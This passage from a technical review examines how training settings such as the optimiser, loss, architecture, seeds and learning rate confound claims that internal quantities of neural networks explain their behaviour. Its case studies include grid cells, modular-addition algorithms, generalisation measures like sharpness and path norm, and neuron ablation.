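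The reply came with code that produced square lattices from simple Gaussian targets, using a network that resembled Banino and colleagues' original, with 50% dropout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices vanished when they reduced the dropout or replaced the optimiser, Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent. Neither change made the network worse at navigating.

Both sides accept that the shape of the target largely determines the pattern. Sorscher and colleagues regard the surround as a simple, biologically plausible constraint under which the task yields grid cells, while their critics think that choosing such a target builds the result into the experiment. The critics' argument is stronger, because recordings of real place cells do not show the surround. A further paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and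 colleagues, 2023), concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Path integration is still relevant. In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the field and conclude that it explains a feature of real grid cells that the early dispute mostly overlooked. These cells come in modules, groups whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal lattices, but these are rotated relative to one another. Adding path integration aligns them. Dorrell and Whittington also calculated the best code for position when neurons are scarce, with and without path integration, under a linear and a nonlinear objective. Only the linear one keeps rewarding a code for separating positions that are already easy to tell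 apart.

| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | place cells | place cells with several preferred spots |
| Path integration | one module of grid cells | several modules of grid cells |

Only the bottom right cell of the table matches the brain. With more neurons than positions, place cells are best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington proposed the nonlinear objective, so they are not neutral about the column that uses it, though other groups' networks support the effect of path integration on alignment. On this view, the task contributes to grid cells only when combined with a suitable objective, non-negative activity and a limited number of neurons.

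Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, used no place-cell targets. Their network of 2,048 neurons predicts its next sensory observation from incomplete earlier ones. Each neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to, a restriction known as Dale's law. Their main network developed 58 grid-like units. Only 3 developed without Dale's law, and none developed with a learnable bias (a constant added to each neuron's input).

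The number of grid-like units varies widely between seeds. Ten networks with the original settings had 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The main network, with 58, was about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the one without Dale's law, with 3, was about 1.4 below it. If each count comes from a single network, the difference is weak evidence that Dale's law matters. Wang and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with different levels of noise, memory decay and masking (the share of each observation that they hid). Place cells appeared at almost all settings. Grid-like units appeared mainly at high noise and did not emerge when masking was heavy.

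### Architecture and the two modular-addition algorithms

In the grid-cell case, changing the settings often removed the structure. Changing the architecture can also alter how a network computes the answer while leaving its performance perfect. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* for modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so 9 + 7 = 4.

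Earlier work had found that small transformers place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face. If a and b lie at angles α and β, the network can find their sum by adding the angles, using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This is the Clock algorithm, which requires multiplying numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others, can compute these products because its weights depend on the input.

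Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers in which attention was constant, so that it could only average its inputs. These networks learned the task too, by what they call the Pizza algorithm. The average of the two points on the circle is their midpoint:

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4. Their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that joins 2 and 8. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so later layers can read the sum from the line without multiplying the inputs. The method doesn't work for opposite numbers, such as 11 and 5, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network can compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are in different orders.

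This weakness also helps tell the two algorithms apart, because confidence in the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Using this and other tests, Zhong and colleagues found that networks with constant attention were mostly Pizza-like and those with ordinary attention were mostly Clock-like. Changing the width or attention strength could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Someone who had examined only ordinary transformers might have concluded that modular addition requires the Clock.

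McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute that these are separate algorithms. They analysed groups of neurons as well as single ones, and argue that transformers and simpler networks all carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group narrows down the answer in its own way, and together the groups single it out. Both findings can be true at different levels of description. Networks combine several partial answers in all the architectures tested so far, but how they compute each partial answer needs testing in every new architecture.

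### Loss functions and class separation

Image classifiers offer a case in which the loss function changes an internal quantity and two behaviours at once. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained one architecture, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs with nine different training objectives. They then measured class separation in the last hidden layer:

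class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance over all pairs)

If activations are on average 0.2 apart for two images of the same class and 0.5 apart for any two images, the separation is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that all images of the same class produce activations in the same direction.

The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave a separation of about 0.35 and an accuracy of 77.0% on ImageNet. A variant, cosine softmax, gave about 0.64 and 77.9%. Across the losses, higher separation tended to go with higher accuracy on ImageNet. But the networks with high separation did worse when Kornblith and colleagues froze them and trained only a new linear output layer on other image collections. A plausible reason is that pulling the representations of all dogs together discards differences between dogs that another task may need. The choice of loss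 made little difference when the researchers retrained the whole network on the new task.

So a researcher might call class separation a sign of good features after seeing only the ImageNet results, or a sign of bad ones after seeing only the transfer results. Neither correlation shows that separation is the cause, since an objective could also affect accuracy in other ways. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) came closer to testing this in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, which studies an extreme form of class separation where the activations for each class shrink towards a single point. Weakening this collapse improved transfer to new datasets, while strengthening it helped networks detect inputs unlike their training data. That supports a causal role for separation, although the methods that control collapse may change other things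 too.

### The optimiser and the axes of activation space

Interpretability researchers often examine activations one coordinate at a time, which makes sense only if single coordinates mean something. In a transformer, all layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. They do this through matrices, so rotating the axes of the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give almost exactly the same function. The architecture therefore gives little reason for any single coordinate to be special. But in trained language models, a few coordinates tend to have far larger values than the rest.

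Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the reason in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few extreme values dominate. They ruled out two possible causes, the normalisation step between layers and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

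Adam divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 1), plain gradient descent moves along the line through (4, 1), whichever axes are used. Adam's first step divides each number by its own size, so it moves along (1, 1). Rotating the axes so that the first one points along the gradient changes the gradient's coordinates to (4.1, 0), and Adam then moves straight along it. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when the architecture has no preferred axes.

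Elhage and colleagues also trained a transformer with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and each layer, so that the layers no longer shared a set of axes. It performed as well as an ordinary transformer even though its kurtosis was close to that of a normal distribution, so the model did not need the outsized coordinates.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) later extended the result to a much larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. They used Muon, an optimiser that does not rescale each coordinate separately. The kurtosis of the model's activations exceeded that of a normal distribution by 0.04, compared with about 1,800 for a standard model. The researchers also changed the normalisation and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), so the optimiser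 may not account for the whole difference. Still, a large value in one coordinate of a language model may be due more to its optimiser than to language.

### Seeds and small samples

The seed affects some quantities much more than others. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the same pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues then repeated the pretraining with 25 seeds, so that others could check whether a finding holds for the training procedure or only for one released model.

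The PolyPythias runs do the same for a newer type of language model, with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. They were generally stable in task performance, the linguistic information that probes can decode and the phases of training. This is reassuring for those quantities in small models, but other quantities may be less stable. In Wang and colleagues' ten networks, the number of place-like units had a standard deviation of 4.9 around an average of 299, while the number of grid-like units varied by almost two-thirds of its average. A researcher therefore has to check how much the quantity in the claim varies across seeds.

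Few seeds also make accidental correlations likely. Suppose that a researcher has five networks and ranks them by test accuracy. A measure unrelated to accuracy can put them in 5! = 120 equally likely orders. One of these matches the accuracy ranking exactly and another reverses it exactly, so the chance of a perfect relation in either direction is 2/120 = 1/60. Now suppose that the researcher tries 40 such measures, all independent of each other. The chance that at least one gives a perfect ranking is

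1 − (59/60)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.49

Forty measures is a realistic number, since Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 in their study of generalisation. Real measures overlap, which somewhat lowers the chance of an accidental perfect ranking, but researchers also try different layers, datasets and versions of each measure, which raises it. With seven networks instead of five, the chance that one unrelated measure ranks them perfectly falls to 1/2,520, and the chance that at least one of 40 does so falls to 1.6%. A researcher who cannot train many more networks can choose the measure on one set and test it on a few new networks.

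However, more seeds do not help if a setting is responsible for the correlation. In the earlier example of eight networks at two learning rates, adding networks at the same two rates would only make the correlation look more reliable. Statistical adjustment can help in such cases if the settings vary enough.

### Choosing settings when compute is limited

A full sweep quickly becomes too large to run. Five settings with three values each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 729 runs with three seeds per combination. Changing one setting at a time from the original recipe takes only 11 combinations, or 33 runs.

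The starting point of such a search can affect its conclusions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only a low learning rate with strict clipping gave hexagonal grids. Changing either setting from that combination destroys the hexagons, which shows that both matter. But if the search starts from a high rate with loose clipping, changing only one setting still gives no hexagons, and one might wrongly conclude that neither matters. A claim that a structure is robust therefore needs tests that start from the settings that produced it.

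Changing one setting at a time also misses settings that matter only in combination. Adding 15 random combinations of all five settings, with one seed each, would bring the total to 48 runs and catch some of these cases. Separating the effect of a combination from that of its seed requires averaging over many runs. Wang and colleagues' sweep used a new seed for every network and included 100 networks at each noise level. The remaining runs are best used for extra seeds near the settings where the structure seems to disappear. Three successes out of three are not much evidence of reliability, since a structure that appears in only half of all runs will appear in all three one time in eight.

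The settings most worth varying are those that could plausibly affect the measured quantity. That means the optimiser for a claim about single coordinates, the loss for a claim about the last layers of a classifier, and the attention and width for a claim about an algorithm. If the training targets could already contain the claimed structure, as in the grid-cell case, they should come first. The loss and optimiser can also change whether and when a network groks. Settings that differ between conflicting studies are good candidates too, and the values tested should cover the range that other groups use.

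A structure may be missing from a network simply because training failed, so researchers should compare only networks that have learned the task, as judged by a test such as the 10 cm limit on position error. They should also set the criterion for the structure in advance. In Wang and colleagues' main network, lowering the grid score threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number of units that passed from 58 to 542.

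Training a large language model even 33 times is usually infeasible. Public collections such as MultiBERTs and PolyPythias let researchers check a result across seeds without any new pretraining, but the runs for each model size share nearly all their other settings. Researchers can vary more settings in smaller models, but they then have to show that the result carries over to the large one.

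## Separate the quantity from the training settings statistically

After training networks with many different settings, researchers usually compare networks that share some of those settings, to avoid attributing a setting's effect to the internal quantity. Methods differ in which settings they hold fixed and how they combine the comparisons, and these choices can reverse the conclusion about the quantity.

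### A grid of 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues built the best-known collection of this kind. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network with every combination, for a total of 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In a full grid like this, no setting is correlated with any other. For example, deep networks have a high learning rate exactly as often as shallow ones. They repeated the grid several times, and once on photographs of house numbers, which brought the total to more than 10,000 networks, and they got similar results.

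They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01. If they had used a fixed number of steps instead, the networks that train faster would have fitted the training data more closely, and the final training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. Stopping at a common loss removes most of this difference. To save time, they estimated the loss from 100 random batches, so the final losses still varied slightly around 0.01, and even this small variation had a τ of 0.15 with the gap.

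They also left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Networks trained with it generalise better, but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01. Had they included it, any quantity that reflects the training loss would have seemed to predict generalisation, when it only separated the networks with augmentation from those without.

### Varying one setting at a time

Jiang and colleagues show how a τ calculated over the whole grid can mislead. They imagine a measure that depends only on depth and is random among networks of equal depth. In their grid, this measure would have a τ of 0.362, although it contains no information about the weights.

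They therefore propose a second score, Ψ (psi), which they calculate in three steps:

1. Choose one setting, such as batch size, and fix the other six. This leaves three networks that differ only in batch size. Calculate τ for these three.
2. Repeat this for all 3⁶ = 729 combinations of the other six settings and average the results. The average is the measure's score for batch size.
3. Calculate the score for each of the other settings in the same way. Ψ is the average of the seven scores.

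The depth-only measure had a Ψ of 0.11. It does well for depth but scores about zero for everything else, so its Ψ cannot be much higher than 1/7, or 0.14.

| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, with perturbations of a fixed size | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Sharpness, with perturbations relative to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
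| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound comes from learning theory. Its main component is the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplied over all layers, and a small product guarantees a small gap. In the grid, however, a larger bound tended to go with a smaller gap for all seven settings. The bound did worst on depth, with a score of −0.91, because every extra layer adds a factor to the product while deeper networks had smaller gaps. The guarantee is still valid, but it is too loose for these networks to constrain the order of their gaps.

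The path norm is the product of the squared weights along each route from input to output, summed over all routes. Its score was positive for every setting, but far higher for depth (0.93) than for the others.

Sharpness did best, especially the version that perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, which largely avoids the rescaling problem. This version measures how large a perturbation a network can take, in the worst direction, before its training error reaches 10%. It scored 0.82 for depth, 0.76 for learning rate, 0.74 for weight decay, 0.57 for batch size, 0.30 for optimiser, 0.27 for width and 0.15 for dropout. The average, 0.52, is higher than the score of the true gap with a little noise added. Networks that differ in one setting often have nearly equal gaps, so a little noise can put them in the wrong order.

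However, Ψ does not remove confounding by the setting that varies. The batch-size score of 0.57, for example, comes from a cleaner version of Keskar and colleagues' comparison and is open to the same objection. The stronger evidence for sharpness is that all seven scores are positive. If sharpness had no effect, each of the seven settings would have to move sharpness and the gap in the same direction for separate reasons. The τ within each learning rate in the eight-network example was a stricter test than Ψ because it compared networks with identical settings. Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards finding causes.

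### Conditional mutual information

Their other test measures how much the order of two networks on some measure reveals about the order of their gaps, once some of the settings are known. For any two networks, there are two yes-or-no questions: does the first have the higher value of the measure, and does it have the larger gap? If the settings are unknown, the mutual information between the two answers depends only on τ. The share of pairs in which the two orders agree is a = (1 + τ)/2, and

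information = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

For relative sharpness, τ is 0.484, so the orders agree in 74% of pairs. The formula gives 0.18 bits out of a possible 1, close to the reported 0.174.

The test accounts for training settings by sorting the networks into groups that share the same values, calculating the information within each group and averaging the results. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), which describes a contest that used the test to score entries, gives the example of two learning rates and two depths, which make four groups. In the original study, Jiang and colleagues repeated the calculation for every choice of up to two settings and kept the lowest result. A measure therefore gets a high final score only if no two settings can explain its link with the gap.

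| Measure | No settings known | Depth known | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound | 0.219 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Relative sharpness | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| True gap plus noise of 5 percentage points | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.050 |

The score for the number of weights falls to zero, as it should, because depth and width determine that number. The spectral bound has the highest initial score because mutual information ignores the direction of a relation, but it loses most of its information once depth is known. Relative sharpness keeps most of its information when depth is known. Its small final score would correspond to a τ of roughly 0.27 if the relation were equally strong in every group.

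The test ignores the direction of a relationship, which is a weakness when testing theories. One variant of the spectral bound had a final score of 0.056, slightly above relative sharpness, although it too ranked the networks in the wrong order. The test also assumes that settings affect the gap only through some measurable quantity. If three or more settings are confounders, the rest can still create a correlation after two are fixed. Fixing all seven doesn't help in a grid with one network per combination, because each group then contains a single network with nothing to compare it to.

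### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) object to Ψ in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, arguing that a theory is only as good as its worst prediction within the range it is supposed to cover. Suppose a measure correctly predicts the effect of a change in settings in 19 cases out of 20 and always gets the twentieth wrong. Its average error is only 5%, but anyone who offers it as an explanation of generalisation has to explain the twentieth case.

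They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples, using ten seeds for each. They call two combinations that differ in only one setting, such as a depth of 2 versus 3, an environment. Each environment has ten networks per combination, which makes 100 pairs of networks. The sign error is the share of these pairs in which the measure and the gap change in opposite directions. They discarded pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images. Width hardly affected the gap, so this removed most of the comparisons of width, leaving 328 environments out of 4,000.

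Each of the 24 measures tested was wrong about every pair in at least one environment, so none did better than chance when judged by its worst environment.

This standard is severe because even a useful measure is likely to fail somewhere among thousands of environments. All 24 measures had a worst case of 100%, so the worst case cannot show which is best. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore use it as a starting point for investigating where each measure fails. On house numbers alone, the path norm predicted the effect of depth without error. One flatness measure was reliable when depth increased from three blocks of layers to four but not from four to five, and nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Many measures also predicted the size of the gap better than a constant guess did, even in the worst case.

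The averages in the later study also differed from those in the earlier one. When depth varied on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance, whereas relative sharpness had scored 0.82 in the earlier grid of 2,187 networks. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most networks in the earlier study had dropout, while none in the later study did. A high Ψ in one range of settings may therefore not hold in another.

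Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that a measure can predict well without being a cause. For example, a support vector machine, a linear classifier, picks the smallest weights that separate two classes by a given margin, and the norm of those weights gives a valid limit on its error. Multiplying all the weights by ten after training changes the norm but none of the classifications, so the norm is informative only because the training rule ties it to the data.

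### Partial correlation and fractal dimension

Partial correlation is a simpler way to adjust for a setting. One predicts the quantity from the setting by regression, does the same for the gap, and correlates what is left over from the two predictions. For a single setting Z, the result is

r(XY given Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

Suppose the learning rate has a correlation of 0.9 with a quantity and 0.8 with the gap. If the correlation between the quantity and the gap is 0.72, the numerator of their partial correlation is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the learning rate can account for all of the correlation between them. If their correlation is 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.31.

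Research on fractal dimension shows how this adjustment can change a result. If training continues after a network has fitted its data, the weights keep moving, and the fractal dimension describes how densely their path fills space. To estimate it, researchers sample n points from the path and join them with the shortest tree of straight lines. If the tree's length grows as nᵐ, the dimension is 1/(1 − m). For example, points scattered over a square give m = ½ and a dimension of 2. Several theoretical results suggest that a lower dimension should go with a smaller generalization gap, and *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* reported this correlation across a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes.

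Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the grid in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They mostly found the same positive correlations, such as 0.78 for a seven-layer network trained on handwritten digits. But for the same networks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts, had a correlation of −0.98 with the gap. They then held the batch size fixed and adjusted for the learning rate. The table shows some of the results, for paths measured either by ordinary (Euclidean) distance between weights or by differences in the loss on each training example.

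| Network, data and distance | Correlation in the whole grid | Partial correlation at each batch size, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, digits, Euclidean | 0.67 | 0.63, −0.08, 0.17, 0.00, 0.22, 0.08 |
| 7 layers, digits, Euclidean | 0.78 | 0.81, 0.68, 0.29, 0.26, 0.26, 0.19 |
| 7 layers, digits, loss-based | 0.88 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.69, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 |
| 5 layers, house prices, loss-based | 0.78 | 0.06, −0.10, −0.67, −0.65, −0.49, −0.65 |

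In the five-layer network trained on digits, the learning rate accounts for most of the apparent link at every batch size except the smallest. More of the link remains after accounting for the learning rate in the seven-layer network, especially for the loss-based distance.

Tan and colleagues conclude too much when they take a partial correlation that is not statistically significant (p above 0.05) to mean that the learning rate explains the original correlation. With six learning rates and ten seeds, there are about 60 networks per batch size, and a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. A value of 0.22 is therefore not significant, but it is compatible with either no relation or a moderate one. They also suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure because more of its partial correlations are significant, but on house prices the significant ones are mostly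 negative, the opposite of what the theory implies.

They also ran a test based on conditional mutual information, which shuffles the values among networks with the same learning rate and batch size. For the seven-layer network on digits, the link between the loss-based dimension and the gap was not significant in this test at four of the six batch sizes, although all six partial correlations were significant. Partial correlation removes only a straight-line trend (here, between ranks), so some of the learning rate's effect can remain. Shuffling within groups removes all of that effect, but leaves only the differences between ten seeds, which may be too small to detect. If the methods disagree, plotting the networks at each learning rate separately helps.

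### Sharpness and the learning rate

Relative sharpness was the most successful measure in the grid of 2,187 networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether that success extends to newer networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture, which should have made a correlation easier to find. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.

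Their comparison of language models comes closest to eliminating confounding. They took 50 of the 100 BERT networks that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned with identical settings but different seeds, so the settings could not create or hide a correlation. The τ between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the networks' errors ranged from about 45% to 95%.

The group also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, flatter ones clearly generalised better. Across all the convolutional networks, τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs before measuring sharpness. Among transformers, even those with the same augmentation showed no strong positive relation.

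The learning rate explains much of this pattern. In both architectures, a higher learning rate gave flatter networks, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. When training starts from random weights, high learning rates often improve generalisation too, so flat networks tend to do well. This doesn't always hold for fine-tuning. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large set of captioned images, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet. Higher learning rates again went with flatter networks, but they also disturbed the features learned in pretraining, and the flatter networks made more errors on sketches and other unusual images.

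A shared cause would produce this reversal. If flatness itself improved generalisation, flat networks should do better in both situations, unless another effect of the learning rate outweighed the benefit. Researchers who suspect a particular setting can test other quantities the same way, by looking for a task where the setting has the opposite effect on behaviour and checking whether the quantity's correlation with behaviour changes sign.

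Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that learning rate, batch size and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay all help determine how much random noise there is in training. This weakens the earlier evidence from Ψ, because a measure that tracks this noise will score well on all three settings, and those scores should not count as three independent successes. Relative sharpness had some of its highest scores on these settings, though its score of 0.82 for depth needs a different explanation.

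They also show why no single definition of sharpness may work for all data, using a linear model with each coefficient written as the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum is a good sign if many inputs matter about equally, so choosing between the two definitions requires knowing something about the data.

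### Fragile measures and corrupted images

One can also run the comparison in reverse and check how much the quantity varies among networks that behave almost identically. *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) reports such a test with ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on pictures of clothing. With small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, about 0.1 using Adam at the same learning rate, and at least 100,000 using Adam at a tenth of that rate, while the test error hardly changed.

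The path norm's weakness was already visible in the grid of 2,187 networks, where it scored 0.93 for depth but only 0.05 for learning rate. Zhang and Louis found that it can also drift within a single run. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it kept rising after the network reached 100% training accuracy.

They propose scoring a measure's fragility as its spread among networks with nearly equal test error, minus the spread that comes from seeds alone. Path norms, several spectral measures and standard measures from PAC-Bayes theory (which limits the average error of networks with randomly perturbed weights) all had high scores. The number of weights scored about zero because it is perfectly stable, but Jiang and colleagues found it uninformative once depth and width were known, so stability is not enough to make a measure useful.

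A measure can also vary too little. One of the PAC-Bayes measures gave almost the same values for networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although their test errors were very different. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound that depends on the architecture and the data but not on the trained weights. It ranked the three datasets correctly, but it cannot reflect any effect of the optimiser. Some researchers would call that a defect, since optimisers do influence which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis accept this, but they object to measures that change greatly when the test error and the predictions do not.

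*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, uses CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage. Measures that predicted the gap on clean images did not reliably predict it on damaged ones, though sharpness did comparatively well on both. The results again depended on which setting varied. In one of the three architectures, many measures were close to chance or worse at ranking networks that differed in learning rate, but were better at ranking networks that differed in weight decay.

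Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest difference between training accuracy and accuracy on damaged images. A score of 0 means always choosing the best network, and 1 means always choosing the worst. The best sharpness measure scored 0.13, compared with 0.18 for accuracy on held-out clean images and 0.39 for random choice. The uncertainty ranges for sharpness and held-out accuracy overlap, so it is unclear whether sharpness is more useful.

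They also adjusted calibration error, the mismatch between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. It scored 0.21 before they removed the part that training loss and training error could predict, and 0.31 after, so much of its usefulness came from how well the network had fitted its training data.

### Limits of adjustment

Holding a setting fixed can make a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose the learning rate affects the gap only through sharpness. Differences in learning rate give sharpness a variance of 1, seeds add 0.01, and the gap equals sharpness plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Across all networks, the correlation between sharpness and the gap is √(1.01/1.26) ≈ 0.90. Among networks with the same learning rate, it is √(0.01/0.26) ≈ 0.20, because sharpness barely varies. A study needs about 200 networks to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. With 60, it would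 probably miss the correlation, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that sharpness and the gap were correlated only because the learning rate affected both.

The slope is more informative than the correlation in such cases. In this example, one extra unit of sharpness adds one unit to the gap at every learning rate. If the learning rate were purely a shared cause, the slope within each rate would be zero. But with 60 networks, the slope's standard error is about 0.65, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 1 from 0. The adjustment leaves too little variation in sharpness, though it is not biased here. Training many more seeds would help, as would changing sharpness by some means other than the learning rate.

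Discarding networks that fail to reach the target loss can make the training settings correlated with each other. Jiang and colleagues discarded such networks, and Dziugaite and colleagues dropped 300 of their 10,000 runs. These shares are small, but failures tend to cluster at certain settings. Suppose a grid has 100 networks at each combination of two learning rates and two depths, and only 80 of the deep networks at the high rate fail to converge. Half of the low-rate networks are deep, but only 20 of the 120 remaining high-rate networks are. The grid was designed to keep learning rate and depth uncorrelated, but they are now correlated, so some of the effect of depth will look like an effect of learning rate. Comparing only networks of equal depth solves this, but the 20 deep networks that converged at the high rate may still be unusual, for example because of lucky starting weights.

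Keeping every run would let differences in training loss dominate the comparison, so it is better to report how many runs failed at each setting and repeat the analysis with other cut-offs. Nakai and colleagues varied their main cut-off, a training loss of 0.01, which they had not fixed in advance. Most comparisons held when they changed the cut-off, but some, including the result for adjusted calibration error, reversed when they removed it.

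Researchers can adjust only for settings that they recorded. A setting that is the same for every network cannot confound a study, but the results may not hold when it changes. Tan and colleagues trained some networks on random labels and then on the correct ones, which made them generalise badly. In two of the cases they tested, these networks had a lower fractal dimension than normal ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. No network in the original grid had started with random labels, so no analysis of the grid could have revealed the problem. Settings that vary without being recorded are a more serious problem because they can confound the comparison. The risk is particularly high with networks downloaded from several research groups, which may have used different data filtering, augmentation or training lengths without documenting them.

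## Change the quantity and see whether behaviour changes

Changing the quantity by experiment avoids two limits of statistical adjustment, which cannot account for unrecorded settings and works poorly when little variation in the quantity remains after adjustment. Suppose a researcher prepares 40 training runs, picks 20 at random and adds a penalty to their loss that halves some internal quantity. If the two groups then behave differently, differences in data or learning rate could explain this only by chance, because they did not affect which runs got the penalty.

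If researchers change a quantity by penalising it during training, the experiment shows the effect of the penalty, which may not be the effect of the quantity. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a pill prevents strokes without showing that it does so by lowering blood pressure. Researchers can change an internal quantity only by changing the loss, the weights, the activations or some other part of training, and that change is a confounder if it also affects behaviour in another way. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a part does not matter, because removing it may not change behaviour if another part does the same job.

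### Removing selective neurons

A class-selective neuron responds much more strongly to one class of input than to the others, for example to pictures of cats. Researchers often cite such neurons to explain what a network is doing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on them, using an index from neuroscience:

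selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means equal averages for every class, and 1 means only one class activates the neuron. A neuron that carries a little information about many classes gets a low score, so Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information and got similar results.

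Morcos and colleagues set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole feature map. If networks depend on selective units, removing these units should do the most damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less. Depth may account for part of this negative correlation, since selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell. When each layer was analysed separately, the negative relation came mostly from the early layers, and the later ones showed none.

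They also found that batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, made units less selective. Since the technique usually improves accuracy, they suggested that selectivity might even be harmful. But batch normalisation changes much else in a network, so it could easily lower selectivity and raise accuracy independently.

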